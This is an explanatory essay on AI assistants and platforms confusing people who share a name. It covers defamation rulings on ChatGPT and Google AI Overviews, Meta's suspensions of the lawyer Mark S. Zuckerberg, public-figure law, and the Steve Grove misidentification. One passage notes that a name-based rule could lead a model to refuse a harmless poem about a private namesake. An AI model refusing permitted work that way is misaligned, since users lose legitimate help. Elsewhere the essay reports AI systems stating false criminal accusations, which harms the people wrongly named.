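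The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and Riehl, the only person who received it, had always been sceptical. American law sometimes presumes that a serious accusation causes harm, but this one concerned a public lawsuit, so Walters could not rely on that presumption without proving actual malice. He would probably have struggled in England too, where the law requires serious harm. Inforrm suggests that a statement is unlikely to cause such harm if its only reader disbelieves it.

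The Walters decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that a disclaimer protects an AI company from defamation claims. It concerned one experienced user who had seen several warnings and didn't believe the answer. A standard warning on every answer gives a reader no particular reason to doubt a specific one. If such a warning always defeated a claim, a company could avoid defamation liability just by including it in every answer.

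Lambert lists situations that *Walters* leaves open, including those in which many people receive the answer, a reader believes it, or the claimant can show financial loss. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims such a loss. It alleges that customers left after reading a false AI statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

### Two publishers and another company's scam

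The Munich claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) describes a Google search on 20 January 2026 for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested the second word.

The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described how the alleged scam worked, such as by luring customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying, and advised readers how to respond. Another search six days later produced a similar answer, which added that the company charged for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that had never taken place.

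Both summaries cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention either publisher. The published judgment blacks out the names of the dubious firms, so it is unclear how closely they resembled the publishers' names. One summary also said the publishers often changed their names to avoid identification. A difference in name should have helped tell the companies apart, but the summary presented it as further evidence of fraud. Google pointed to forum complaints about name changes, but none of the linked pages described a name change connecting the publishers to the dubious firms.

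### Why the summary was Google's own statement

Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that German law distinguishes between direct and indirect liability for a violation like this. A company that makes a harmful statement is directly liable for it. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is indirectly liable, and only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google argued that the more lenient rule should apply because its Overview only displayed information from other websites.

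The court disagreed, partly because the Overview had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. Its main reason was that the Overview made claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the dubious firms, so the connection had to be Google's own. Volokh made much the same argument about the false link between Battle and the convicted terrorist.

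In 2018, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, gave two reasons for treating search engines leniently. People could not use the internet without them, and a search engine cannot investigate whether every page it lists is lawful. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can find information through ordinary links, and Google can compare its summary with the pages it used without contacting their authors. The second point is especially important for conflation, because anyone can see that a cited article is about another company without investigating the publishers' business.

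The court also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. They could not sue the websites Google cited, because those sites had never accused them of anything. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, no one might be liable for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

The publishers did not have to prove fault, because the order they sought is meant to stop a violation, not to compensate for one (LG München I, 2026, in German). Google had to prove that the most damaging claims were true. It submitted bad customer reviews, but the court held that complaints by unknown users did not prove what they alleged.

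The publishers lost on only a few points, one of them because of the burden of proof. They had also asked the court to stop Google from stating that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court considered that statement too mild to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

### Source links and warnings

At the hearing, Google argued that readers could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company is normally liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. The Overview likewise made sense on its own, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable.

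Google's argument also conflicted with its reason for offering the feature. The court observed that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone considered it unreliable and had to check every link.

The Georgia and Munich courts treated warnings differently partly because the facts differed. ChatGPT warned Riehl repeatedly, while Google's Overview answered a question about fraud with "Yes". The Munich judgment doesn't settle whether a prominent warning beside the accusation would change the outcome. But its point about further research would still apply, since a warning is mainly an instruction to readers to do that research themselves.

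### How far the Munich ruling reaches

The order forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards the publishers no damages. It is a preliminary injunction from a regional court and does not bind other courts. Google told The Decoder in June that the decision was "not yet final" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Becker and Hill's *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"* (2026) reported on 9 July that Google had indicated it would appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force.

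The ruling also concerned companies. The court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law but does not protect companies, so it decided the case under German rules on a business's reputation. A person confused with a namesake could probably argue similarly, since German law also protects personal reputation, but a court would first have to consider how the GDPR affected the claim.

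Vetrugno sees the decision as part of a trend. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for AI Overviews under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up. On 12 May 2026 a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That appeal could lead to the court's first ruling on the issue.

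Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The judges thought that readers understood the text as a summary of other people's websites, for which the search engine only provided the technical framework. Grünecker considers this closer to how European law has traditionally treated intermediaries.

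The Berlin reasoning works best when a summary is faithful to its sources. It is less persuasive when the summary merges two people with the same name, because readers who think they are reading a summary of other websites will assume that at least one of those websites makes the accusation.

### Starbuck and Murray

In October 2025 the activist Robert Starbuck, who had already sued Meta, sued Google in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI allegedly made between August and October of that year, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. He says the AI invented both the accusations and their sources. A Google spokesperson, quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, replied that the claims mostly concerned an earlier chatbot, Bard, and that the company had dealt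 with them in 2023, although the complaint dates the 22 statements to 2025.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. She had to assume his factual allegations were true and decide only whether he might win, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed him. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory.

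Google relied on *Walters* and on its own disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation. Riehl's disbelief, which counted against Walters, might have mattered less in Delaware.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. He alleges that its responses said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams would not rule out that these statements were accurate, because no evidence had been gathered yet and she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour. The statements are poor evidence on their own, because a chatbot that makes up criminal convictions could also make up a user count. Google's internal records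 should show whether the number is real.

In *Murray v. Alphabet* (2026), a Utah man alleges that an AI Overview falsely linked him to sex crimes. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, he alleges in his complaint that the accusations appeared only in the Overview and that the AI composed them itself. The article mentions no namesake with such a record, so on this account the AI invented the accusations, though a similar record belonging to another Murray could still turn up.

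Unlike in *Walters*, people apparently believed what they read about Murray. He says strangers confronted him in shops, clients cancelled contracts and people he had hired to clean his home stopped coming. If he can prove this, Google could not argue, as OpenAI did, that the answer had only one reader, who doubted it, and caused no harm.

### A piano teacher with a senator's name

None of these American cases involved a private person confused with a public figure. Suppose Owen Marchbank teaches piano at his home in Dayton, Ohio, and a state senator with the same name resigned after taking gifts from a road contractor. A parent searches for "Owen Marchbank piano Dayton" and reads in the AI summary that Marchbank teaches piano in Dayton and resigned from the state senate over the gifts. She cancels her daughter's lessons, and two other families do the same.

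The table compares how the Georgia and Munich approaches would treat the teacher's claim.

| Question | Georgia | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Would readers take the summary as fact? | Probably, if this parent had no special reason for doubt | Yes, because it makes sense without the links |
| Must the teacher prove fault? | Yes, at least negligence | Not to obtain an injunction |
| Who must prove whether it is true? | Probably the teacher, because bribery is a public concern | The company, for a claim this damaging |
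| What could he obtain? | Compensation for lost pupils | An order to stop, with fines for breaches |

The teacher has a stronger case than Walters on two of the Georgia grounds, because the parent believed the summary and the teacher can name the pupils he lost. Negligence would be hard to prove, since he would need evidence of how the software chose its sources and what a careful company would have done. If each of the three families paid $40 a week for 40 weeks a year, he has lost $4,800 a year, and an expert witness could easily cost more than that.

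He could get the false sentence removed more easily in Munich, but an injunction would not compensate him for lost income. German courts generally award damages only if the defendant was at least negligent, so he would face some of the same difficulties in seeking compensation there.

### Whose status sets the level of fault

The company might argue that the teacher should have to prove actual malice because the scandal concerned a senator. American law requires public officials to prove actual malice so that people can discuss them without fearing a lawsuit over every honest mistake. An assistant that reports senators' misconduct will sometimes confuse a senator with somebody else. If courts judge every such mistake by the lower standard of negligence, companies might make their assistants say less about politicians.

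However, the standard depends on who is suing. In Adams's summary of the US Supreme Court's rule, actual malice is required if "the alleged victim of the defamation is a public figure". The piano teacher has never run for office or joined a public debate, and his namesake's career does not make him a public figure. He should therefore have to prove only negligence.

The reasons for the rule support the same conclusion. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court explained that public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a false accusation, and that they have generally accepted the risk of public attention. The teacher lacks the senator's access to the media, and he did not accept any risk by having the same name.

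The false summary itself cannot make him a public figure either. If an accusation of political corruption were enough, a company could strengthen its own defense by making a more sensational accusation.

The company also cannot treat the summary as being about the teacher for one purpose and the senator for another. If readers understood it to be about the senator, the teacher's claim fails because he cannot prove identification, so his status doesn't matter. If they understood it to be about the teacher, his own status applies.

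The subject of the accusation still matters, because a court could find that bribery is a matter of public concern even though the teacher is a private individual. He would then probably have to prove that the claim was false, and he would need evidence of actual harm unless he could also prove actual malice. Falsity and harm should not be difficult to prove, since he can show that he never sat in the senate and can name the families who left.

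As with the two Lorna Tavishes, the senator would have to prove actual malice if the summary attributed the teacher's old drunk-driving conviction to him.

### After the company learns of the mix-up

The legal position changes most when the victim reports the error to the company, as Battle did to Microsoft, because a repeated mistake is then harder to excuse.

Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first false statement in his complaint dates from 14 August. Adams did not know exactly what the letters contained, but thought they might have identified the same accusations. If the staff responsible for the AI's answers knew of the accusations and could have acted but did not, that would be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove what those people knew, because showing that a letter reached the company is not enough.

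Notifying the company should help people whom an AI confuses with someone else more than people about whom it invents claims. Telling Google that Starbuck never shot anyone doesn't warn it that the chatbot will next invent a nanny who accused him of abuse. But if the piano teacher explains that he is not the senator, the company can recognise every version of the mistake, whether the summary mentions the gifts, the contractor or the resignation. A useful complaint would quote the false summary and the search that produced it, and give each man's town and occupation.

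In the Munich case, the publishers complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not handle the complaint through that email address and directed them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

The court suggested that a company might not have to check an AI summary until somebody complained about it. But once the publishers complained, Google should have compared the summary with its sources rather than acting only on obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this duty may matter more to search engines than the finding that the summary was Google's own statement, because it affects how they handle every complaint.

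By the time of the ruling, Google's summaries had changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still granted the injunction because Google had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and its summaries varied from one search to the next. A similar order might have helped Battle, since the false results about him kept coming back after Microsoft removed them.

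### When a user repeats the error

A person who repeats a false AI answer can be liable too. Lambert imagines a newspaper reporter who asks an AI platform about a well-known college football player. The platform replies that police arrested the player in his first year on suspicion of drunk driving and that he was credibly accused of cheating in high school. Both statements are true of another college player with the same name. The reporter publishes them without checking, and the player sues the newspaper and the AI company, claiming that the article ruined his chance of a professional career.

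Copying the answer accurately would not be a defense for the newspaper. In American law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible as the person who first made it, and Section 230 would not protect the paper for its own reporter's words. The outcome would probably depend on fault. If the player was a public figure, he would have to show that the reporter knew the claims were false or seriously doubted them, and careless reporting is usually not enough to prove that.

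A less prominent player would need to prove only negligence, and the AI company's warnings would help his case against the newspaper. A reporter who had read that the system makes mistakes would struggle to justify not checking which team the arrested man played for. The same warning could therefore protect the AI company and weaken the user's defense.

The AI company could still be liable. Unlike Riehl, this reporter believed the answer, and thousands of people read her article. The player could argue, as MacIsaac did, that the company should have expected someone to repeat the accusation. The company would reply that a professional reporter had ignored its advice to check. A court might hold both the company and the newspaper liable, since the company supplied the false claim and most people who saw it read it in the newspaper.

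The rule also applies to people who are not journalists. If the parent in Dayton forwards the summary about the piano teacher to 25 other families, she has published it to all of them. Similarly, Murray's complaint, as described by Reason, alleges that the mother of the people who cleaned his house learned of the accusations and called him a "sex offender". She allegedly admitted that she had spread that description around town before he could tell her it was false.

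## Judging public-figure status from a name: the case of Mark S. Zuckerberg

A piano teacher who shares a state senator's name is still a private person. But software often has little more than a name to go by, so it can mistake a private person for a celebrity or for someone impersonating one. Facebook repeatedly mistook Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indianapolis, for someone impersonating the company's founder, Mark E. Zuckerberg, to whom he is not related.

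### Nine suspensions in eight years

The lawyer sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, on 2 September 2025. He alleges in his complaint that Meta disabled his firm's page five times and his personal account four times in eight years (Rogelberg, 2025, *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta*). Each time, he says, the company accused him of "impersonating a celebrity" and of not using an "authentic name".

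News reports give other numbers. The BBC's *Mark Zuckerberg* lists five suspensions, probably because it counts only the firm's page. The Star's *Why Mark S. Zuckerberg is suing Facebook's parent company, Meta* (2025) gives nine but reverses the split, with at least four suspensions of the business page and at least five of the personal account. Mark S. Zuckerberg told the reporter that he could prove only these and that the total was surely above ten.

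He gave Meta plenty of evidence of his identity. According to the lawsuit, the company made him scan his driver's license and credit card after every suspension and send videos of his face. NewsNation's *Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg to sue Facebook* reports that he also told Meta he had practised law under his own name for more than 38 years. The problem dates back to at least 2011, when the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook reportedly disables account of attorney Mark S. Zuckerberg* quoted a statement in which he said he had to send Facebook his bar association license "just to get them to believe that I exist".

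Meta therefore had several identifiers besides his name and still disabled the accounts. It had marked one of the accounts as verified, The Indiana Lawyer reported. Perhaps Meta did not keep the results of its checks, or the system that flagged the name did not use them. The company has not said publicly which happened.

Meta treated the name as if it could belong to only one man, so it assumed anyone else using it was a fraud. This wasn't a conflation, because Meta did not think the lawyer was its chief executive. The State of Washington did confuse the two men in 2020, when it sued the lawyer instead of the founder over the alleged financial exploitation of a vulnerable adult.

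Some suspicion of a new account in that name is reasonable, because a company that never questioned such accounts would expose its users to fraud. The Indiana Lawyer describes a scam that promised people money from Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, after which people hoping to collect flooded Mark S. Zuckerberg's law office with calls. But once Meta had seen the lawyer's license and face, it had no good reason to suspect him again because of his name.

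Getting an account back sometimes took four to six months. The lawyer had spent about $11,000 advertising pages that nobody could see while they were disabled, and he compared this to paying for a billboard and having the owner throw a blanket over it. He sued in Marion Superior Court, an Indiana state court, for breach of contract, negligence and two related claims, and asked for an injunction to stop further suspensions. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta. No, not that Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he also wanted his advertising money back and his legal fees covered.

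He did not sue for defamation, presumably because Meta had made its accusation only to him. The court therefore did not need to decide whether he was a public figure.

Meta restored the account within days. It told Quartz that it had disabled the account "in error" and was trying to prevent a repeat. The only later source on the lawsuit is a weak one, an undated Now I Know newsletter titled *Why is Mark Zuckerberg Suing Facebook?* It says Mark S. Zuckerberg had not dropped the suit because he still wanted the injunction and his fees. No report of a ruling or settlement turned up.

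### How a court decides who is a public figure

To decide whether a claimant is a public figure, American courts look at what the claimant has done and how much attention the public has paid to it. The main test comes from the 1974 ruling in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented a young man's family in a civil claim against the policeman who had shot the young man dead. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely accused Gertz of helping to frame the policeman and called him a "Leninist".

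The Supreme Court described two main ways to become a public figure. A few people have such general fame or notoriety that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, someone becomes a public figure for a limited range of issues by taking part in a particular controversy, usually to influence its outcome. The Court accepted that a person might become a public figure without doing anything, but expected this to be extremely rare.

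The Court treated Gertz as a private individual, although he had served on civic bodies, written several books, and was well known in some circles in Chicago. He had no general fame, since none of the prospective jurors at his trial had ever heard of him. He also had not joined the controversy about the policeman, because he had only represented a client and had never discussed the case with the press.

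Later courts defined the limited category in more detail. *Waldbaum v. Fairchild Publications* (1980) concerned the dismissed president of a consumer cooperative that ran supermarkets. The D.C. Circuit first identified the public controversy, then examined the president's part in it, and then considered whether the disputed statement related to that part. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, was a public figure of this limited kind.

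A judge cannot get any of the facts needed for these steps from a name. The name "Elmer Gertz" does not show whether its owner spoke to reporters, and "Mark Zuckerberg" could be the head of Meta or a bankruptcy lawyer in Indiana.

Courts come closest to judging public-figure status by name when they test for general fame. *Waldbaum* describes a celebrity whose name is a "household word", and the court allowed judges to consider surveys of how many people recognise the claimant's name. Such a survey would badly mislead a court about the Indianapolis lawyer. Nearly everyone would say they had heard of Mark Zuckerberg, and nearly all of them would be thinking of Facebook's founder. To measure the lawyer's own fame, the survey would have to show his photograph or describe his practice.

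### The same man on different topics and dates

Suppose a blogger falsely wrote that the lawyer had forged a driver's license to get his Facebook page back. A court might well find that the lawyer was a public figure for his dispute with Meta, because he has given interviews about it and runs a website about sharing the founder's name.

A court might also decide that Mark S. Zuckerberg was not a public figure. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a woman's heavily publicized divorce had not made her a public figure, even though she had held press conferences about it. The Court reasoned that public interest in a private dispute does not by itself make it a public controversy.

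If the blogger instead wrote that the lawyer had stolen a client's money, the accusation would have nothing to do with the lawyer's dispute with Facebook, so he would probably count as a private individual. The founder would be a public figure in both cases.

Status can also change with time. On *Mark Zuckerberg, Indiana Bankruptcy Attorney*, the website about his name, Zuckerberg recalls that anyone who searched Google for "Mark Zuckerberg" in 2004 would have found only him. Two years later, he writes, the same search would not have found him at all. The lawyer had not changed, but a Harvard student with the same name had started a company, and searches now led to the student.

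People can lose public attention too. In 1958 Ilya Wolston made the news by failing to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage. A book published in 1974 wrongly listed him as a Soviet agent. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979) the Supreme Court held that he had not been a public figure even in 1958, so it did not have to decide whether sixteen quiet years would have ended that status. Two justices would have ruled for him because of the time that had passed.

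An assistant that relies on its training has particular trouble with dates, because the text it learned from covers many years. It might treat Wolston as a figure in a current spy scandal, or miss that a schoolteacher began leading a national campaign last month.

### How one added detail changes the odds

Before an assistant can consider whether someone is a public figure, it has to work out which person the user means. Basic probability helps with this. The figures below are assumed, not measured.

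Suppose 95 percent of questions that identify someone only by a famous person's name are about the famous person. Out of a million such questions, 50,000 would be about somebody else.

Now the user adds a detail, such as "the bankruptcy lawyer in Indianapolis". Assume that people asking about an ordinary bearer of the name are 1,000 times likelier to add this detail than people asking about the famous one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the user still means the famous person:

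P(famous | detail) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × L]

Here *p*, the chance that the question concerns the famous bearer before the detail is considered, is 0.95. *L* is 1,000, meaning the detail is 1,000 times as likely when the question concerns an ordinary bearer. With the detail, the chance that the question concerns the famous bearer falls to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 1,000), or 0.95 ÷ 50.95, which is about 1.9 percent.

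Counting questions gives the same answer. If one in five of the 50,000 questions about an ordinary bearer of the name includes the detail, that is 10,000 questions. The rate is a thousand times lower for the 950,000 questions about the famous person, or one in 5,000, so 190 of them include it. So only 190 of the 10,190 questions that include the detail are about the famous person.

The result depends heavily on both inputs. The table gives the chance that the user means the famous person, first for a name with a starting chance of 95 percent and then for one with a starting chance of 99.9 percent.

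| How many times likelier the detail is for an ordinary bearer | Starting at 95% | Starting at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No detail | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 66% | 99% |
| 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 50% |

For a name as well known as Mark Zuckerberg, the last column is probably closer to the truth. The detail that almost settled who was meant by the first of the two names leaves an even chance that the second refers to the famous person. If the user added another, independent detail that was 100 times more likely for an ordinary bearer of the name, that chance would fall to about 1 percent.

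The word "bankruptcy" is much weaker evidence that a user means the lawyer than it seems. The lawyer promises on his website that he "will rule the search for 'Mark Zuckerberg bankruptcy'", but a person who types those words may want to know whether Meta's founder has gone broke. "Bankruptcy lawyer" is better evidence, and "bankruptcy lawyer in Indianapolis" is better still, because hardly anyone would add that to a question about the founder.

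### When a name is enough

When a user asks about a rare, famous name without giving other details, an assistant will usually be right to answer about the famous person, because there are few other people the user could mean. The lawyer's website mentions HowManyofMe.com, which claimed that only one Mark Zuckerberg existed in the United States. There were at least two, but the name is plainly uncommon.

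A question that gives only a name is also evidence that the user means the celebrity. People rarely add a town or a job when asking about a celebrity, but they usually do when asking about an obscure person, because they realise that the name alone won't find them.

Asking "Which one?" every time would also burden users. If a name refers to the famous person 95 percent of the time, the assistant would trouble 19 people unnecessarily for each person it helped. At 99.9 percent, it would trouble 999. Users would soon learn to click past the question without reading it, making it useless when it was needed. An assistant that treated every named person as possibly private might also refuse to discuss a senator's voting record.

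This argument works for the average question, but the errors all fall on the same few people. An assistant that always assumes the name refers to the founder may be 95 percent accurate overall, but it will be wrong every time a question about the lawyer gives only his name. This is how one person can face nine suspensions while almost nobody else notices a problem.

The size of the harm also matters. If an assistant gives the founder's birthplace to someone who wanted the lawyer's, the user loses a minute. The harm is greater when the famous person has a criminal conviction. If a tenth of the 50,000 wrong answers mentioned the conviction, the assistant would attribute a crime to an innocent person in 5,000 of every million answers, and some of the users who received those answers would be landlords and employers.

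The argument also depends on the name being rare and the question giving no other details about the person. With a common name, even a well-known bearer may account for only a small share of the questions, and there may be several well-known bearers. If the question mentions a town, an assistant that ignores it is ignoring the evidence most likely to correct its mistake, as TransUnion did with birth dates.

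After the first suspension, Meta also had more than the lawyer's name to go on. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 new accounts called Mark Zuckerberg are fakes, and a real Mark Zuckerberg is 100,000 times more likely than an impostor to produce a valid license and a video of the matching face. By the same formula, the chance that an account with this evidence is fake falls from 99.9 percent to about 1 percent. The evidence would be weaker if the impostor were a good forger, but Meta could then have examined the license more closely. The name was not new evidence when Meta disabled the account again because of it.

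### What developers' rules say about public and private people

AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people, and these rules often depend on whether a person is public or private. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave. Under its 2025 versions, a model should not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For public figures, a model may provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It could give a public official's office phone number, for example, but not a personal one.

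As in *Gertz*, the right answer depends on the kind of information as well as on the person. But the privacy rule does not define a public figure or mention people who share a public figure's name. The document's general advice on unclear requests fills part of this gap. A model should usually make a reasonable assumption and state it, but should ask first if the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious. That advice could work well for namesakes, provided the model detects that the name could refer to more than one person.

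In 2025 Anthropic published the system prompts for its Claude 4 models, the text that the company adds to conversations in its own apps to instruct the model. The prompts included a rule against creative writing about "real, named public figures". If a user asked for a comic birthday poem for a friend called Mark Zuckerberg, a model that judged by the name alone might refuse, even though the friend was a lawyer in Indianapolis and the rule did not apply to him.

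The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgement. It includes individual privacy among the values Claude should weigh, but sets no test for who is a public figure. Like the *Model Spec*'s privacy rule and the system prompts, it has no specific instruction about namesakes. Both companies revise these documents often, so later versions may be more specific.

A model that relies on judgement can consider a person's role and so reach the right answer about the lawyer, which a fixed list of famous names never could. But nobody can tell from the rule what the model will do when a user supplies only a name.

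### Names that models do not recognise as names

Rules about private people cannot protect someone if the model does not realise that a word is a person's name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested this with more than 12,000 real but unusual names. (The Pham behind the WhoQA test is a different researcher.)

Each name was one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a mineral, a bacterium or a medical syndrome. For example, Albanir is a rare Brazilian name that looks like Albania, and Adomite is a real surname that looks like the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into five short texts that would make sense whether the name belonged to a person or a thing, then asked twelve models to pick out the personal information. One of their examples begins, "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site."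 The next sentence refers to "the culprit", but popular models still took Adomite for a substance.

GPT-5 recognised popular American first names as people's names 97 percent of the time. It recognised the unusual names 72 percent of the time overall, but those that resembled minerals only 12 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, did better, at 86 percent overall. Newer generations of models generally missed fewer names, so these rates may already be out of date.

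The texts were deliberately hard. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often got wrong. Both the volunteers and the models had much less trouble with ordinary names.

The main test did not cover names that are also ordinary words or places, because Pham and colleagues removed every exact match they found. Their second experiment included some of these names. It used the summarising step of Clio, an Anthropic system in which Claude summarises users' conversations and is instructed to leave out names and other personal details. When they ran this step on conversations containing popular first names, about 7.6 percent of the summaries still included the name. Most of the names left in were also names of places or organisations, such as Austin and Virginia.

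The two kinds of mistake can affect different people. A model that associates "Mark Zuckerberg" too strongly with the founder may attribute the founder's biography to the lawyer, while a model that mistakes the name Adomite for a mineral may repeat a private person's details because it doesn't recognize that they belong to a person. People make the second kind of mistake too. Quartz reports that in 2009 Facebook banned a Sioux user named Robin Kills The Enemy because an employee thought the name was fake.

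## How to tell namesakes apart before answering

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot and killed a 37-year-old woman, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X uploaded images of the officer and asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask, and Grok generated a made-up face. By that night, people were sharing an invented face with the name Steve Grove.

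MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that at least two men with that name came under attack, although neither had anything to do with the shooting. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and had never been to Minnesota, according to Tuquero (2026) in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*. He woke to find accusations on his Facebook page, then Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. In *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, Hillis (2026) quotes one of thousands of posts about him: "Let's find his address and whole history."

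People, not an assistant, made the link to these two men. Grok supplied a face, but none of the reports describes a chatbot supplying the name, and nobody has established where the name came from. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) suggests that people either ran the fake faces through facial recognition and got a false match or took the name from the newspaper's publisher. The gun-shop owner does look like the man in the fake images, which gives the first guess some support. Even if software suggested the name, users chose to post it as fact. One Facebook post, reproduced by Thompson (2026) in *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, gave the county prosecutor's phone number and told readers to demand Grove's prosecution.

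### Answering "Who is Steve Grove?" on 8 January

An assistant that searched the web that day could easily have repeated the accusation. *Who is Steve Grove?* (Kumari, 2026) offers to explain "who he is and why he killed" Good, but also states that the authorities had not confirmed the name. A summary that left out the second point would have cast suspicion on everyone named Steve Grove. If it had also drawn on the publisher's staff page, it would have merged the two sources and reported that a newspaper executive shot Good in the street.

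On the morning of 8 January, a good answer would have been something like this:

> Steve Grove is the chief executive and publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and the author of *How I Found Myself in the Midwest*. Since yesterday, social media posts have also used this name for the ICE agent who shot Renee Good. I found no official or reliable news report supporting this, and the unmasked face in those posts was generated by AI. I found nothing connecting the publisher to the shooting.

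The first sentence uses the identifiers on the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Steve Grove* page. The rumour belongs in the answer because many people who typed the name that day had probably just read it.

The answer leaves out the gun-shop owner because he was a private individual, and giving his town and trade to everyone who asked about the name would have helped angry people find him. If a user had asked whether Steven Grove of Springfield was the agent, the assistant should have said that he denied it and had never been to Minnesota.

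By that afternoon the Star Tribune had identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, though the Department of Homeland Security refused to confirm it. An assistant could then have told users that news organisations had named a different man. It would still have needed to describe him as an ICE officer, since a well-known British television presenter is also called Jonathan Ross.

### How Wikipedia handles shared names

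Wikipedia's editors decide in advance where a shared name should lead. Under the May 2024 version of the site's disambiguation guideline, they should first look for a *primary topic*. A person is the primary topic for a name if readers who search for it are much more likely to want that person than any other, and more likely to want that person than all the others combined. Much greater lasting importance can also make someone the primary topic.

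If a name has a primary topic, it leads straight to that article, and a *hatnote*, a short line at the top, links to the alternatives, as on the page for Michael Dobbs. If nobody is clearly primary, the name leads to a disambiguation page that lists the candidates. The page for John Quested lists a Royal Air Force officer (1893–1948) and a film producer born in 1935. These short descriptions are enough for a reader to choose.

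Under the guideline, editors are not supposed to pick whoever "first comes to mind", because that depends on where they live and what interests them. They look at evidence such as page traffic and usage in books and news, then discuss it. A language model that answers from its strongest association does roughly what the guideline warns against. The guideline also allows people with variants of a name to share a page, so the page for Fred Smith includes men called Frederick Smith. An assistant likewise needs to consider variants to notice that Steven Grove and Steve Grove might be different people.

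The most useful of these devices for an assistant is the hatnote, a line above the answer such as "This is about the state senator". With a hatnote, the assistant doesn't have to question every user or assume that they all mean the famous person. Most users need only a second to read it, and those who meant someone else can see that the answer is about a different person.

Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, editors must immediately remove contentious claims about a living person that have no source or a poor one. If the person is not a public figure, editors must "seriously consider" leaving out any suggestion that they committed a crime until a court has convicted them. Wikipedia is similarly cautious about the word "murder." *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* explains that the article on Renée Good's death is titled "Killing of Renée Good" because no one has been convicted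 in the case.

The policy also forbids using court records to support claims about living people. This helps avoid confusing namesakes, though the policy does not mention that benefit. An editor who found a conviction in a court index would have to decide whether it belonged to the article's subject, often from little more than the name. Under the policy, the editor must wait until a reliable publication has covered the case. Newspapers also mix people up, as Harry Kennedy found, but a reporter has at least had the chance to check the person's identity.

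### Library headings and researcher numbers

Libraries use *authority files*, lists that give each author one heading. When a second John Smith publishes a book, a cataloguer adds something to his heading, usually a birth year, a fuller name or an occupation, and lists his books under it. The entry also records pen names and former surnames, so that one author is not mistaken for two. When cataloguers could not tell several authors apart, they traditionally put them under one heading and marked it as undifferentiated. Anyone who used that heading could see that its books might be by different people, whereas readers of Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle were not told that it might describe more than one person.

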